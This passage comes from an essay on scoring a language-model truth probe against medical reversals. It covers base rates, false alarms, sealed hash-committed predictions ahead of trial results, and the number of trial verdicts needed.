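Out of 1,000 accepted claims, the probe would correctly flag 18 of the 30 false ones and wrongly flag about 49 of the 970 true ones. Nearly three in four warnings would be false alarms, so abandoning a treatment because of one would be reckless. But a flagged claim would be nine times as likely to be false as an average one, which is a good reason to test it. Prasad and Ioannidis want trials to give priority to practices that are costly, widespread and weakly supported, and a probe's warning could be another criterion.

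The chance that a flagged claim is false depends heavily on the share of all claims that are false. With the same probe, that chance would be 11% if 1% of claims were false, and 79% if 24% were, as in the trials that Herrera-Perez and colleagues reviewed. The 79% figure is probably too high, because a probe that reacts to controversy would wrongly flag more true claims about disputed practices.

The rates of 60% and 5% are invented, and measuring them for a real probe requires verdicts on which expert beliefs are wrong. Researchers could estimate them roughly now by testing a model whose training text ends in 2013 on reversals of expert belief published from 2014 to 2017. The usual problems would be leakage of later text into the training data and the weakness of such models.

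Even good rates would not show that the probe reads a truth variable, because experts are probably less sure of the claims that later fail. The researcher has to use the same formula as for forecasts to check whether the probe improves on the experts' probabilities.

### Sealed predictions

As with forecasts and open conjectures, the practical answer to a missing verdict is to record the probe's readings before the verdict exists. For medicine, this could work as follows:

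1. List trials of established practices that are under way but have not reported results.
2. Write a pair of short statements for each, such as "activity trackers help people lose weight" and "activity trackers do not help people lose weight". Include enough pairs in which the negated statement is the accepted one to keep negation from giving the answer away.
3. Fix the model, the probe and the threshold for a flag. Record the probe's readings and the model's stated answers.
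4. Ask specialists for the probability that each practice will hold up, as an estimate of S.
5. Seal the file by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents. The code does not reveal the scores, but anyone can use it later to check that the file has not changed.
6. Open the file when the trials report, and compare.

Sealing the scores prevents the researcher from trying fifty probes and reporting only the one that happened to match the results. It also keeps the scores from influencing the specialists or entering the training text of later models. The choice of trials should not depend on the probe, because if researchers test only the practices it flags, they won't learn how many of the others fail. The same procedure would work for replications of published experiments.

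The researcher also has to decide in advance what evidence settles a question, because experts may dispute a trial's result for years. In 2007, the COURAGE trial found that routinely opening narrowed heart arteries in patients with stable angina was no better than starting with the best drug treatment. Prasad and Ioannidis report that use of the procedure fell by 13% within a month but had recovered by 2010. They propose that reviving a contradicted practice should require evidence at least as rigorous as the trial that contradicted it, which would also be a sensible rule for scoring.

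The sample size needed depends on how well the probe works. The figures below are for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Share of claims that are false | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 24% | About 30 |
| 30% | 15% | 24% | About 300 |
| 30% | 15% | 3% | About 1,800 |

The middle row is probably the most realistic target, and separating the probe's contribution from the experts' doubts would require even more verdicts. The three journals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues searched published roughly 130 trials of established practices a year. If about a fifth are inconclusive, as in the 2013 study, collecting 300 verdicts would take about three years. Drawing claims at random from all of accepted medicine would be much slower, because few would be false and most would never be tested in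 a trial.

It is hard to know whether anyone has begun a sealed test, because one can stay private until its results are in. Zhang and Evans (2025) carried out a related retrospective study in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*. They measured how improbable the abstracts of more than two million papers were under five open models, using papers published just after the models' training cutoffs. The most improbable papers were overrepresented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted.

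This measure therefore detects departures from what a field expects, but does not separate good departures from bad ones. It uses the models' output probabilities instead of a truth probe, and compares them with how scientists received the papers, not with whether the findings were true. It is closer to an estimate of S than of M, and could usefully supplement the specialists' answers in a sealed test.
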